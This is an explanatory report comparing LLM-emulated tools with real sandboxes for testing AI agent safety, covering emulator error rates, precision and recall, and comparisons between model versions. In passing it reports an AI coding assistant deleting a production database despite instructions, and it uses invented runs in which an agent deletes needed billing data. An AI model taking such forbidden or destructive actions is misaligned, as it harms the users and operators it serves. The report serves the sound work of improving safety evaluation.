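# Emulated tools and real sandboxes as ways of measuring the safety of AI agents

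## What emulated tools and real sandboxes are, and what a safety test must show

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools over several steps. It can run commands on a computer, send email, query a database or pay a bill. Developers and outside evaluators test agents for unsafe behavior, and every tool call made during a test needs a reply. An emulated tool is a second language model that writes the reply a tool would plausibly have given, without running any command. A real sandbox is an isolated machine or container in which real software carries out the agent's actions. With emulation, testers don't have to build a machine for every scenario, while a real sandbox returns the software's actual output. The question is when the two methods lead to the same conclusion about an agent. Most published evidence addresses this only indirectly, because it compares different benchmarks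 (fixed sets of test tasks) rather than the same tasks in both settings.

### The agent's loop

A run starts when a user gives the agent a task in words. The model reads the task and a list of available tools, then writes a tool call, which is a short structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. Software called the harness passes the call to whatever handles it and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. The full record of messages, calls and replies is called the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

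When an AI agent uses tools, a safety failure can be a harmful action rather than harmful text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) observes that a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

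Tools can be emulated because an agent never sees the state of its environment, only text observations. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment by its state *s* (here, all the files, accounts and messages that an action can read or change), the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* turns state *s* into *s′*, and the probability O(o | s, a) that the agent then receives observation *o*. The agent chooses its next action using only the history of observations and actions so far (and any rewards). A real tool changes the state and reports on it, while an emulated tool produces the next observation directly from the history, without keeping a state.

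### What can answer a tool call

A tool can be implemented in five ways, which differ in what runs, where the reply comes from, and whether an action has lasting effects.

| What answers | What runs | Who writes the reply | Does state persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Nothing | The test's author, in advance | No; earlier actions make no difference |
| Coded mock | A small program that imitates the tool | That program, by fixed rules | Yes, in the mock's own small database |
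| Emulated tool | Only the emulating model | A language model, at the moment of the call | Only as text in the model's prompt |
| Real sandbox | Real software, in isolation | That software | Yes, until the testers reset it |
| Live system | A service that outsiders use | The service, sometimes a person | Yes, and a reset may be impossible |

*PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan tool use, uses a model to emulate the tools. For each call, the model gets the task, the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and a shortened history of recent calls, and it writes a brief result such as a status line. The stated reasons for this design are control, reproducibility and the absence of outside side effects. Because the history is shortened, an early action can drop out of the prompt, and its effects then persist only if a later reply mentions them.

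A coded mock keeps its own records, so its weak point is how accurately its rules copy the real tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal applications, checks this directly by giving the mock and the real tool the same snapshot of state and comparing their replies. Without the shared snapshot, a mock might fail only because it lacks data such as a particular user's ID. The check compares the tools on the same task, but it does not compare how an agent behaves with each.

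The word "sandboxed" can mean different things in this literature. Li and colleagues grade the environments of safety benchmarks as static, LLM-emulated, sandboxed, containerized or live, and their sandboxed class includes synthetic tools that would count as coded mocks in the table above. Only 5 of the 40 benchmarks they survey are containerized or live. ToolEmu, a 2024 system, pioneered the emulated approach to agent safety.

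### An agent frees disk space

This report uses one invented example throughout. A server's disk is 96% full, and a user tells the agent to free some space. A folder named `exports_old` takes up 40 gigabytes. A billing program reads the folder every night, though it looks like a leftover. The agent's only tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The agent checks how full the disk is, lists the largest folders, and deletes `exports_old`.

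With a real shell, someone has built the machine beforehand by creating the folder, filling it, and scheduling the billing program. The listing adds up the sizes of actual files. If the agent searches the scheduled jobs for the folder's name, it finds the billing program that was put there. The delete command prints nothing and removes the files. Details that no one planned can also affect the run. On Linux, for example, deleting a file does not free its space while a running program has it open, so the next check may show the disk as full as before, and the agent may delete something else. Afterwards, the testers can run a script that looks for the folder and starts the billing program to see whether it still works.

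An emulated shell has no disk. When the agent lists a directory, the emulating model writes the listing, and it invents `exports_old` and its 40 gigabytes unless the testers put the folder in its instructions. Later replies have to be consistent with earlier ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that emulates tools, includes evaluation instructions that require changes to the working directory and settings to persist, even though the model has "no access to the real environment state". The delete command gets an empty reply, just as it would from a real shell. But if the agent searches the scheduled jobs before deleting the folder, the emulating model can write either a line that mentions the billing program or an empty result. Both are valid shell output, and if the testers' instructions don't mention billing, nothing determines which is right.

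The two runs also produce different things to score. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the real run, the missing folder is an outcome. The emulated run produces only a transcript, so a judge (typically another language model) has to read it and decide whether the deletion would have done harm.

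How much this matters depends on the use. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) is about training and uses a weather search as its example. There, it is reasonable to care less about whether the emulated service returns Seattle's actual weather than about whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the reply correctly. In the disk-space run, though, the content of a single reply determines whether the deletion is careless or sensible, so a safety test cannot treat different replies as interchangeable.

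### Three conclusions, three kinds of agreement

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 4 of 20 runs. The figure is beyond dispute as a report of those 20 runs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such a statement descriptive. They distinguish it from inferential claims, which generalise beyond the cases observed, and from evaluative claims, such as the claim that one system is safer than another. They write about attacks on chat models, but the distinction also applies to tests of agents. Such a test may have to show that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one model version is safer than another.

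One run is enough to show that the agent *can* delete a needed folder, provided that a real machine could have produced every reply that mattered in that run. A tester can often check this by rebuilding the situation on a real machine. Emulator errors in the other 19 runs do not affect the claim. However, twenty runs without a deletion do not show that deletion cannot happen, since the emulator may never have produced the reply that would have led to it.

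A failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something the test counts as unsafe. An emulated test can get this rate right even if some of its verdicts are wrong, because only the totals have to agree. If it wrongly flags five runs in a hundred and misses five others, the errors cancel out. But the situations must occur in realistic proportions. An emulator that makes every old-looking folder vital will inflate the rate even if each scenario is believable on its own. The rate must also refer to a defined set of tasks, and benchmarks in general are weak on this point. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, that is, on whatever data was easily available.

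A failure rate alone also does not show how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure frequency and severity separately and define a safety score as 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation], with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that deletes a harmless cache (low severity) in 20% of runs scores 0.95, the same as an agent that destroys billing records (high severity) in 5%. In an emulated test, someone has to infer the severity from text as well.

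Comparisons between versions, say before and after safety training, are in one respect easier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for an agent π as G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same metric in simulation and in the real environment. Let the metric be the failure rate. For an old version A and a new version B it follows that

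ψₛ(A) − ψₛ(B) = [ψᵣ(A) − ψᵣ(B)] + [G(A) − G(B)].

The emulated difference equals the real difference whenever the two gaps are equal, however large they are. If the real rates are 30% before training and 10% after, and emulation adds ten points to each, the test shows 40% and 20%, which still gives the correct improvement of twenty points. If the only question is which version is safer, the gaps can differ as long as they don't reverse the order.

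Training can change the gap between an agent's emulated and real failure rates. For example, version B may have learned to search the scheduled jobs before it deletes anything. On a real machine, the search finds the billing program and the agent stops. An emulator whose instructions omit the program may return an empty result, and version B then deletes the folder just as version A did. If the judge's instructions do mention billing, B's emulated failure rate might stay at 38% while its real rate is 10%, and most of the training's benefit would not appear in the test. It is least safe to assume that both versions have the same gap when the new version looks up information that the old one never did.

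The two figures in a comparison must also measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The mistake is easy to make with agents because the figure depends on the number of attempts. If an agent deletes the folder in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, it will delete the folder at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but comparing one version's 10% with another's 65% is meaningless.

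### Validity and reliability

These examples all concern validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, where validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. On this view, validity belongs to a claim together with its evidence, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Here, a test is valid for a conclusion about an agent to the extent that the conclusion would also hold with the tools and circumstances the agent meets in actual use. An emulated test can therefore be valid for concluding that a behavior can happen, but not for concluding that it happens in 20% of cases.

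Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology, has names for the kinds of evidence a safety test needs. Concurrent validity is agreement with another, already validated assessment under the same conditions. Running the same tasks with emulated and real tools checks this, if there is reason to trust the real sandbox as the standard. Predictive validity is success in forecasting later outcomes, such as incidents after release. A real sandbox needs this evidence too, because a machine set up for a test is still not the user's own server. Content validity concerns coverage, and switching between emulated and real tools won't fix gaps in it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evasion of human oversight or self-replication.

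Liu and colleagues list four possible causes when emulated and real results differ. In emulation, the agent may see tidier text than real tools produce, or have a neater set of tools. Its actions may always succeed at once, while real services time out or fail halfway. The scoring may also leave out downsides that matter in practice. In the disk-space run, a deletion that stops partway at a protected file is an example of an action failing halfway, and an emulator that never produces such a reply can't test how the agent handles it.

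Reliability is a separate matter of whether repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. If *p* is instead the share of runs that end in deletion, an agent that always or never deletes the folder scores 1, and one that deletes it half the time scores 0. This kind of consistency doesn't show whether the agent is safe or whether the test is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes failures of coding agents that are "reliable yet invalid", meaning that the runs agree but are wrong.

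An emulator can produce the same pattern in a test. If it returns an empty result every time the agent searches the scheduled jobs, the runs will agree closely and all of them will misrepresent the server. Adding runs does not correct this error. At a measured rate of 20%, the margin of error is about eight points either way with a hundred runs and less than one point with ten thousand, but a ten-point gap between emulated and real tools stays at ten points. Guidance on this subject is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute released in January 2026 with a draft that also covers agents, describes consistent practices to support validity as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluators, published a best-practice document in July that excludes agent evaluations from its scope and lists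 sandbox configuration among the additional questions they raise.

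## How a language model emulates a tool and where it goes wrong

A language model emulating a tool generates replies from its prompt and from patterns it learned in training. The output usually looks right but may still be wrong. Researchers have measured the difference between emulated and real output by sending the same tool calls to a language model and to working code.

### One emulated call

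*Qwen-AgentWorld* prints an example prompt for an emulated terminal. The prompt starts with the model's task, which is to predict the exact output of a Linux terminal, and a list of actions that explains how keystrokes and commands reach the terminal. It then gives the initial state, including the operating system, installed packages and disk size, followed by a few sample exchanges and an instruction for the particular run. In this example, the instruction describes a nearly full disk. A large software package must download normally and then fail during unpacking for lack of space, and a later disk check must show the temporary folder at 100%. The initial state lists 41 gigabytes of free space but the instruction specifies 2, so the model must also infer that the instruction overrides the initial state.

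The harness then adds all the calls and replies so far, along with the new call. The emulated reply is

ô = f(c, h, a),

where *c* is the prompt, *h* the history and *a* the new call. The formula has no term for the current state, which the emulator has to reconstruct from *c* and *h*.

When the agent in the disk-space run asks for the scheduled jobs, the history may fit several different servers. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing emulators, describes this situation with a belief state, b(s) = Pr(S = s | h), which gives the probability of each possible server state s given the history h. Only some of those states include the billing job. The emulator writes one list of jobs, which determines whether the billing job exists for the rest of the run. Only the text of this reply keeps later replies consistent with it.

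Language models also tend to explain their output, which a shell doesn't do. *PhGPO* handles this by instructing the emulating model to write only output, and by stripping any remaining introductions and formatting before the agent reads the reply. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that reasoning models can write realistic tool feedback without access to the actual test environment. The models receive the history, the tools' specifications, the expected reply formats and a reference trajectory, which is an example of how a run goes. A reference trajectory would help less in a safety test, because the most important runs are often those in which the agent does something the example doesn't contain.

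### ToolEmu and its confirmed failures

ToolEmu pioneered this approach, using GPT-4 to write the replies of 311 tools in 36 toolkits. Li and colleagues report that it had 144 test cases in nine categories of risk, and that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. They estimate that emulation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Human evaluators confirmed 68.8% of the flagged failures as real-world risks.

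Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, a term that in statistics normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. Their figure is instead the share of flagged failures that people did not confirm, so the test's precision was 68.8%. Its recall remains unknown, because reviewing only the failures that emulated tools produced cannot show how many others they concealed.

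The 68.8% figure also comes from human judgment of emulated runs, which is weaker evidence than repeating the same runs with real tools. Reviewers can recognise a reply that no real tool would give, but a believable, unsupported reply is harder to catch because an invented server has no true list of scheduled jobs to check it against. Agreement with a real sandbox could therefore be higher or lower than 68.8%.

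Only one of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey belongs to ToolEmu's class. More detailed measurements of emulator errors come mainly from research on training agents, where a wrong reply from the emulator trains the agent incorrectly.

### Testing an emulator against running code

EnvSimBench compares a model's predictions with the results of programs that actually run. For a state *s* and a tool call *a*, the program produces a new state and a reply:

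s′ = T(s, a; ξ) and o = O(s, a; ξ),

where ξ stands for inputs that exist only at the moment of execution, such as the time on the clock. The model receives the state, the call and the source code of the tool. It predicts a reply ô and a list of changes Δ̂, each of which adds, modifies or deletes something. The evaluator applies the list to the old state to get the predicted new state, ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂). The benchmark then gives two scores. Feedback Match is 1 if ô is identical to *o*, and Config Match is 1 if ŝ′ is identical to s′. Otherwise each is 0.

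When an agent deletes the folder `exports_old`, the correct reply is empty, but the correct changes might include the folder's removal, more free space and a new line in the system log. A model that returns an empty reply but leaves out the log line scores 1 on Feedback Match and 0 on Config Match.

To collect the test calls, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as an agent in 191 coded mock environments, including a mutual fund management system and a login system with one-time passwords. They selected 400 calls from 167 of these environments. Of these calls, 100 don't change the state, 50 make one or two changes, 200 make three to six, and 50 make seven to twelve. The benchmark therefore measures how well an emulator reproduces a coded mock one call at a time, with no agent acting on the emulated replies.

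The test covered seven models with their reasoning modes switched off. The first four columns of figures give the share of calls with an exactly correct new state (Config Match), by number of changes. The last column gives the share of state-changing calls with an exactly correct reply (Feedback Match).

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Correct reply when state changes |
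|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 81.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the steepest decline and the lowest score in every group of state-changing calls. The other six models all do better with seven to twelve changes than with three to six, so the number of changes can't fully explain the results. Liu and colleagues found that the large updates at least one model got right mostly repeat a single pattern. For example, blocking ten consecutive days in a property's calendar makes ten changes that differ only in the date. Several unrelated changes are much harder, and no model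 scored above 4% on calls with exactly five changes. Results were similar on a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 at each number of changes from zero to twelve. Models got 53–81% of calls right with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five.

The replies are much more accurate than the states. GLM-5 wrote the exact reply for 81.7% of state-changing calls but predicted the exact state for only 21.3%. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low reply scores largely because they leave out the structure that the tool puts around its message.) For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. Neither the agent nor a judge reading the transcript can tell from such a reply that the state is wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with visible format errors may be safer as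 emulators, since monitoring can catch the mismatch. But catching it requires a reference reply, which an emulated safety test doesn't have.

Switching on the reasoning modes made little difference to how often the models got the new state right. The share of state-changing calls with a correct new state ranged from 10.0% to 23.0% without reasoning and from 19.0% to 24.7% with it, mostly because DeepSeek-V3.2 caught up with the others. Reasoning did help with the wording of replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12% to 61% exact replies, while its exact states rose only from 17.3% to 19.7%. Specialised training also had a limited effect. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained on this task beat all seven large ones overall, with 45.3% correct states against 42.3% for the best of them, but its states were correct on only 2% of calls with five changes.

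### How much exact matching proves

Exact matching is a harsh standard because some values can't be known without running the code. One call in the benchmark verifies a one-time password and changes five fields, including the time of verification. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Among wrong predictions for calls with three or more changes, 23–28% involve such values, which leaves most of the errors unexplained. If every such case counted as correct, GPT-5.4's score on these calls would rise from 19% to about 42%.

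Config Match also treats all changes alike, so a missing log entry counts as much as a missing deletion. But a safety test only needs the emulator to reply to the agent's next call, not to list every change. A model that left the log entry off its list may still answer correctly when the agent lists the folders again, because the delete command is in the history. Config Match therefore probably overstates how often a later reply would be wrong.

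Comparing texts more loosely doesn't solve the problem. *MemWM* (2026), a study of language models that predict text environments, warns that overlap scores can penalize harmless paraphrases and miss errors that change behavior. "The billing job reads `exports_old`" and "the billing job no longer reads `exports_old`" share nearly every word but support opposite decisions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes checking instead whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. This is closer to what a safety test needs, but the result depends on the agent, since a missing billing job misleads only an agent that looks for it.

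In other respects, EnvSimBench is easier than emulating a tool in a safety test. The models saw the true state before every call and could read the tool's code, whereas most emulators have only a description of the tool and a history. Each prediction also started from a correct state, so mistakes could not build up over a run. Low scores despite this help are hard to dismiss. The finer comparisons are less reliable because some of the individual change counts above six have only four to six calls in the original set, so one call moves the score by about 20 points.

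*RLVR-World* (2025) found a similar weakness in text games. It trained a model to predict a game's next state and tested it on 2,954 transitions. The model was right 83.66% of the time when the action changed nothing and 33.80% of the time when the action changed something. Because the games and the training differ from those in EnvSimBench, the weakness is less likely to come from one benchmark's scoring.

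*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) distinguishes changes that an action causes from changes that the environment makes by itself. On a server, the second kind includes a nightly billing run or a log file that keeps growing while the agent works. An emulated shell writes text only when the agent calls it, so these changes happen only if the model includes them in a later reply.

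*From Word to World* (2025) found that models stay consistent over long runs in well-structured environments but drift in open-ended ones. In one experiment, starting the run from real search results raised consistency from 56% to nearly 100%. On a server, the rules for moving and deleting files are well structured, but a given folder could have almost any purpose, and the disk-space verdict depends on that purpose.

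### How an emulator error becomes a wrong verdict

Emulators make up facts, contradict their earlier outputs, and fail to carry changes forward. Any of these errors can cause a false alarm, where the test flags a failure that would not happen with real tools, or hide a failure that would happen with them.

Fabrication includes inventing rules. In one EnvSimBench case, a tool received three valid wildlife sightings. Liu and colleagues print six models' answers, and four of them rejected the sightings for reasons that appear nowhere in the tool's code. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. The other three objected to valid latitudes. An emulated shell that invents rules in this way might answer the command to delete `exports_old` with "permission denied". If the agent then gives up, the run counts as safe, although a real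 shell would have removed 40 gigabytes of billing data. Fabrication can also make a harmless action look destructive. Suppose the agent clears a cache of thumbnail images, and the emulator later reports that the cache held the only copies of customers' photographs. The judge then records a serious loss that was not part of the scenario.

Contradictions occur even when the relevant fact is in the prompt. EnvSimBench includes a call that marks a task as completed, and the state given to the models lists that task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed. In the disk-space run, an emulator might show no job that uses `exports_old`, then report after the agent deletes the folder that the nightly billing job has failed because its data is missing. The judge would see an agent that broke the billing system. On a consistent server, either the search would have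 found the job and this agent would have stopped, or there would have been no job to break. The reverse can also happen. An early reply might show that the billing program reads `exports_old`, and after the agent deletes the folder anyway, a later reply might show the program reading a different folder. A judge who relies on the later reply will clear the agent.

Config Match was built to detect forgotten changes. When a call with three or more changes should have created a new record and the model got the state wrong, it left out the new record in 68–79% of cases. Such an omission can make a careful agent look unsafe. If the agent copies `exports_old` to a backup disk before deleting the original, and the emulator later lists the disk without the copy, the transcript shows lost data and the test wrongly flags the agent. The same kind of error can make a careless agent look safe. If the agent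 deletes the folder without copying it and then starts the billing program as a check, the emulator can leave out the deletion and report a normal run, so the transcript appears to prove that the deletion was safe.

For some replies, a tester can't tell from the transcript whether the emulator made a mistake. If the disk is still 96% full after the agent deletes files, the emulator may have failed to track the deletion, or it may be correctly imitating a server on which a program still has the files open. On a real machine, the tester could check for such a program.

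### Written state, fixed rules and recorded calls

One remedy for forgotten changes is to keep a written record of the state. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator that combines fixed rules with several calls to a language model. The rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments are complete and of the right type. A model then writes the reply using the call, the tool's specification and a short description of the current state, and updates the description. If the cart held three apples and the tool removed one, the new description lists two. In the disk-space run, a line recording the deletion would remain in the emulator's input however long the history became. A version of Gecko that does all of this in a single prompt performed substantially worse.

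Zhang and colleagues also report a rare comparison of the same solutions with emulated and non-emulated tools. They used GPT-4o's solutions to a set of multi-step tasks, which the benchmark's official evaluator had marked as successes or failures. A judge model assessed each solution once with replies from the benchmark's own tools and once with emulated replies. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with the benchmark's tools and 91.3% with emulation, and 87.5% of the failures in both settings. The results agree closely, but the experiment limited the effect of emulation errors. Because the tool calls were already fixed, a wrong reply could mislead the judge but could not change the agent's later actions. The tasks also measured completion rather than safety, and the benchmark's own tools are coded mocks.

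Gecko's rules caught every formal error in the arguments, but its language models, which check the arguments' meaning, caught only 63–71% of the other errors, such as a company's name in a field that requires its stock symbol. An emulator that accepts a wrong argument may report that an action succeeded when the real tool would have refused it. If that action is a deletion or a payment, the test may raise a false alarm by recording harm that could not have occurred.

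*MCP-Persona* replaces the emulator with coded mocks written by a language model. Its developers connected to real services through test accounts and recorded how each tool answered valid calls. They then altered the calls to provoke errors, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining conflicting settings. From these records, the model wrote a Python program to stand in for each tool. The advantage over an emulator is that a program's mistakes stay the same from run to run, so a tester who finds one can correct it for all later runs.

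To check these programs, the developers replayed 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. Half had succeeded on the real service and half had failed. The programs matched the service on success or failure in 94% of cases, compared with 58% for a baseline that simulated the tools from their documentation alone. Because the sample was small, the margin of error for the 94% runs from roughly 84% to 98%. The baseline lacked the recorded calls, so the gap shows the value of those records but doesn't settle whether code is better than emulation. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) also reports a significant gap between real services and emulators that work from documentation, and describes an emulator trained on recorded exchanges to narrow it.

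*MCP-Persona* treats silently accepting an invalid request as the most harmful mistake a simulated tool can make. The documentation-only baseline silently accepted 8 of the 25 invalid calls, and the programs built from records accepted 1. In a safety test, rejecting a valid request may be worse, because it blocks a harmful action that the real service would have carried out and makes the agent look safe. The baseline rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, and the programs rejected 2.

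## How emulator errors and shared model biases distort a failure rate

Some emulator errors create false alarms and others hide failures, so a failure rate measured with emulated tools can be too high, too low, or correct only because the errors cancel out. Precision is the share of flagged failures that would also be failures with real tools. Recall is the share of failures with real tools that the emulated test also flags. A tester who knows both can calculate the real failure rate from the measured one, but a tester who knows only precision can't tell how many failures the test missed.

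### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose testers have 1,000 cases, each a task with fixed background facts, and run the agent on every case once with emulated tools and once with real ones. Let F be the number of cases that the emulated test flags, T the number in which the agent fails with real tools, and C the number that fall into both groups. Precision is C/F and recall is C/T, so C equals F × precision and also T × recall. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by the number of cases gives

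true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall.

All the figures in the formula have to come from the same cases, so precision from one benchmark can't be combined with recall from another. "True" here means only "with the real tools of this test", so any flaws in the sandbox affect the result.

A hypothetical emulated test flags 240 of 1,000 cases as failures, a rate of 24%. Its precision is 70%, so 168 of the flagged cases are failures with real tools. If recall is 80%, those 168 are 80% of all real failures, so there are 210 real failures and the true rate is 21%. If recall is 40%, there are 420 real failures and the true rate is 42%. The emulated rate of 24% is therefore slightly too high if recall is 80%, but far too low if recall is 40%, because the test then misses more than half of the real failures.

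In this example, checking the flagged cases shows that 168 are real failures and 72 are not. The other 760 cases haven't been checked, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 16.8% to 92.8%. To narrow that range, testers have to rerun some of the unflagged cases with real tools. If recall is 80%, 42 of the 760 are missed failures, or about 6 in a hundred. If recall is 40%, 252 are, or about 33 in a hundred, a difference that a hundred reruns would easily reveal.

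Rare failures are much harder to measure. If the emulated test flags only 1% of cases and 70% of those are real failures, the flagged cases contribute 0.7% to the failure rate. If a hundred reruns of unflagged cases then turn up no failures, up to about 3% of unflagged cases could still be failures (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.7% to about 3.7%.

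The agent's own randomness can make an emulator look less accurate than it is. For example, an agent might delete a needed folder in half of all runs, whether the tools are real or perfectly emulated. If testers pair one emulated run with one real run, half of the cases flagged in emulation will turn out safe in the real run, and precision and recall will both be 50% even though the emulator made no errors. The estimated failure rate is still correct, because precision and recall cancel in the formula. Running each case several times in both settings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the agent.

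### Why a published precision doesn't travel

Li and colleagues call ToolEmu's unconfirmed 31.2% a false positive rate, but statisticians would call it a false discovery rate. It is a share of the flagged cases, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the safe cases, so the two can differ widely. In the invented test, the 72 false alarms are 9% of the safe cases if the true failure rate is 21%, and 12% if it is 42%. At the 21% rate, someone who read the unconfirmed 30% as a false positive rate would expect 237 false alarms among the 790 safe cases instead of 72.

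The confusion matters because precision depends on how often the agent fails. If the emulator still has 80% recall and a 9% false positive rate, but the test is run on a safer agent that fails in 50 of 1,000 cases, it catches 40 of these failures and wrongly flags about 87 of the 950 safe cases. Precision drops to 32%, although the emulator has not changed. A tester who applied the old 70% precision to this agent would estimate a true failure rate of 11% instead of 5%. ToolEmu's figure describes the agents and cases its reviewers examined, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a newer agent.

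### When errors cancel in a comparison

Emulator errors do less harm in a comparison if they affect both agents alike. Suppose recall and the false positive rate are the same for an old and a new version of an agent. The flagged rate then equals

false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate.

Subtracting one version's measured failure rate from the other's cancels the contribution of false alarms that occur at a constant rate. Missed failures still shrink the difference. With 80% recall and a 9% false positive rate, a true improvement of 20 percentage points appears as about 14. The two versions are still ranked correctly as long as the emulator is more likely to flag a failing run than a safe one.

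The condition fails if recall differs between the versions. In another invented example, training reduces flagged failures from 30% to 20%. Reviewers confirm 70% of them both before and after training, so the improvement appears real.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the emulated test | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, failures with real tools (70%) | 210 | 140 |
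| Failures the emulated test misses | 90 | 210 |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |
| All failures with real tools | 300 | 350 |

The true failure rate has risen from 30% to 35%. If recall for the new version is below about 47%, that version is worse than the old one even though it appears better, and reviewing the flagged cases does not reveal this.

Recall could fall this way if the new version checks more before it acts. Suppose that, in the disk-space run, training has taught the agent to check whether any program has `exports_old` open. On the real server, the billing program runs only at night, so a daytime check finds nothing. The empty result leads the new version to delete folders, including some that the old version would have left alone. In the emulated run, the testers' instructions mention the billing program, so the emulator returns its name when the agent checks. The agent stops, and the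 judge records a safe run. The old version deleted the folder without checking in both settings, so the emulated test caught its failures.

This example is invented, but measurements of emulators make the general cause plausible. In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues found that on calls that made five or more changes to the state, many models predicted no change. An agent can run into these errors only if it inspects the result of its action. Plain lookups can contain errors too. On calls that left the state unchanged, the seven models' replies matched the tool's exactly in only 66–84% of cases, though many of the mismatches are harmless differences of format. If 5% of lookups contained a misleading error, an agent that made two lookups per run would meet one in about 10% of runs, and an agent that made ten would meet one in about 40%.

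*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that emulate text environments, describes a related problem called "hallucination drift". As an agent explores states absent from the emulator's training data, the emulator's replies diverge from those of any real environment. Safety training that makes an agent more inquisitive could push it into such states.

Researchers sometimes make before-and-after comparisons entirely with emulated tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests whether agents become safer if they may quit a task when they are unsure, using ToolEmu's adversarial mode. In this mode, the emulator receives a description of each case's potential risks and risky actions, and it creates situations that make failure more likely. This is useful for finding situations that an agent handles badly, but it may distort the comparison, because an agent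 with permission to quit may react to hints of danger in the emulator's replies that real tools would not have given. Whether this happens is an open question. Answering it would require rerunning the cases rated safe with real tools, for agents with and without the option to quit.

### One model family in three roles

The emulator errors discussed so far do not depend on which model is being tested. Errors might depend on it if the emulator, the agent and the judge are the same model or come from one developer's family of models. The agent could find a related emulator's replies unusually predictable, which could change how it acts. All three models could miss the same hazard, and the judge could favor text that resembles its own. There is some evidence for each of these effects, mostly from experiments without agents, but none of the studies below measures how much any of them changes a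 safety failure rate.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and perplexity summarises these probabilities, with lower values for more predictable text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families of open models. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when a model processed answers from its own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so a model gave its own family's text roughly twice the probability per token. These were chat answers, and the difference may be smaller for tool replies, because many have a rigid format and some, such as an empty reply to a delete command, contain no text.

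Predictable replies might change an agent's actions, but this is a conjecture. They could make a careless agent less likely to investigate further, or prevent confusion that leads to mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained with emulated tools and tested elsewhere. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a single model write both the search queries and the search results during training. They report that agents trained this way outperformed earlier ones trained with external search, and worked with real search engines without further adjustment. This suggests that the agents had not come to depend on their own predictable replies, since they should then have struggled with the switch.

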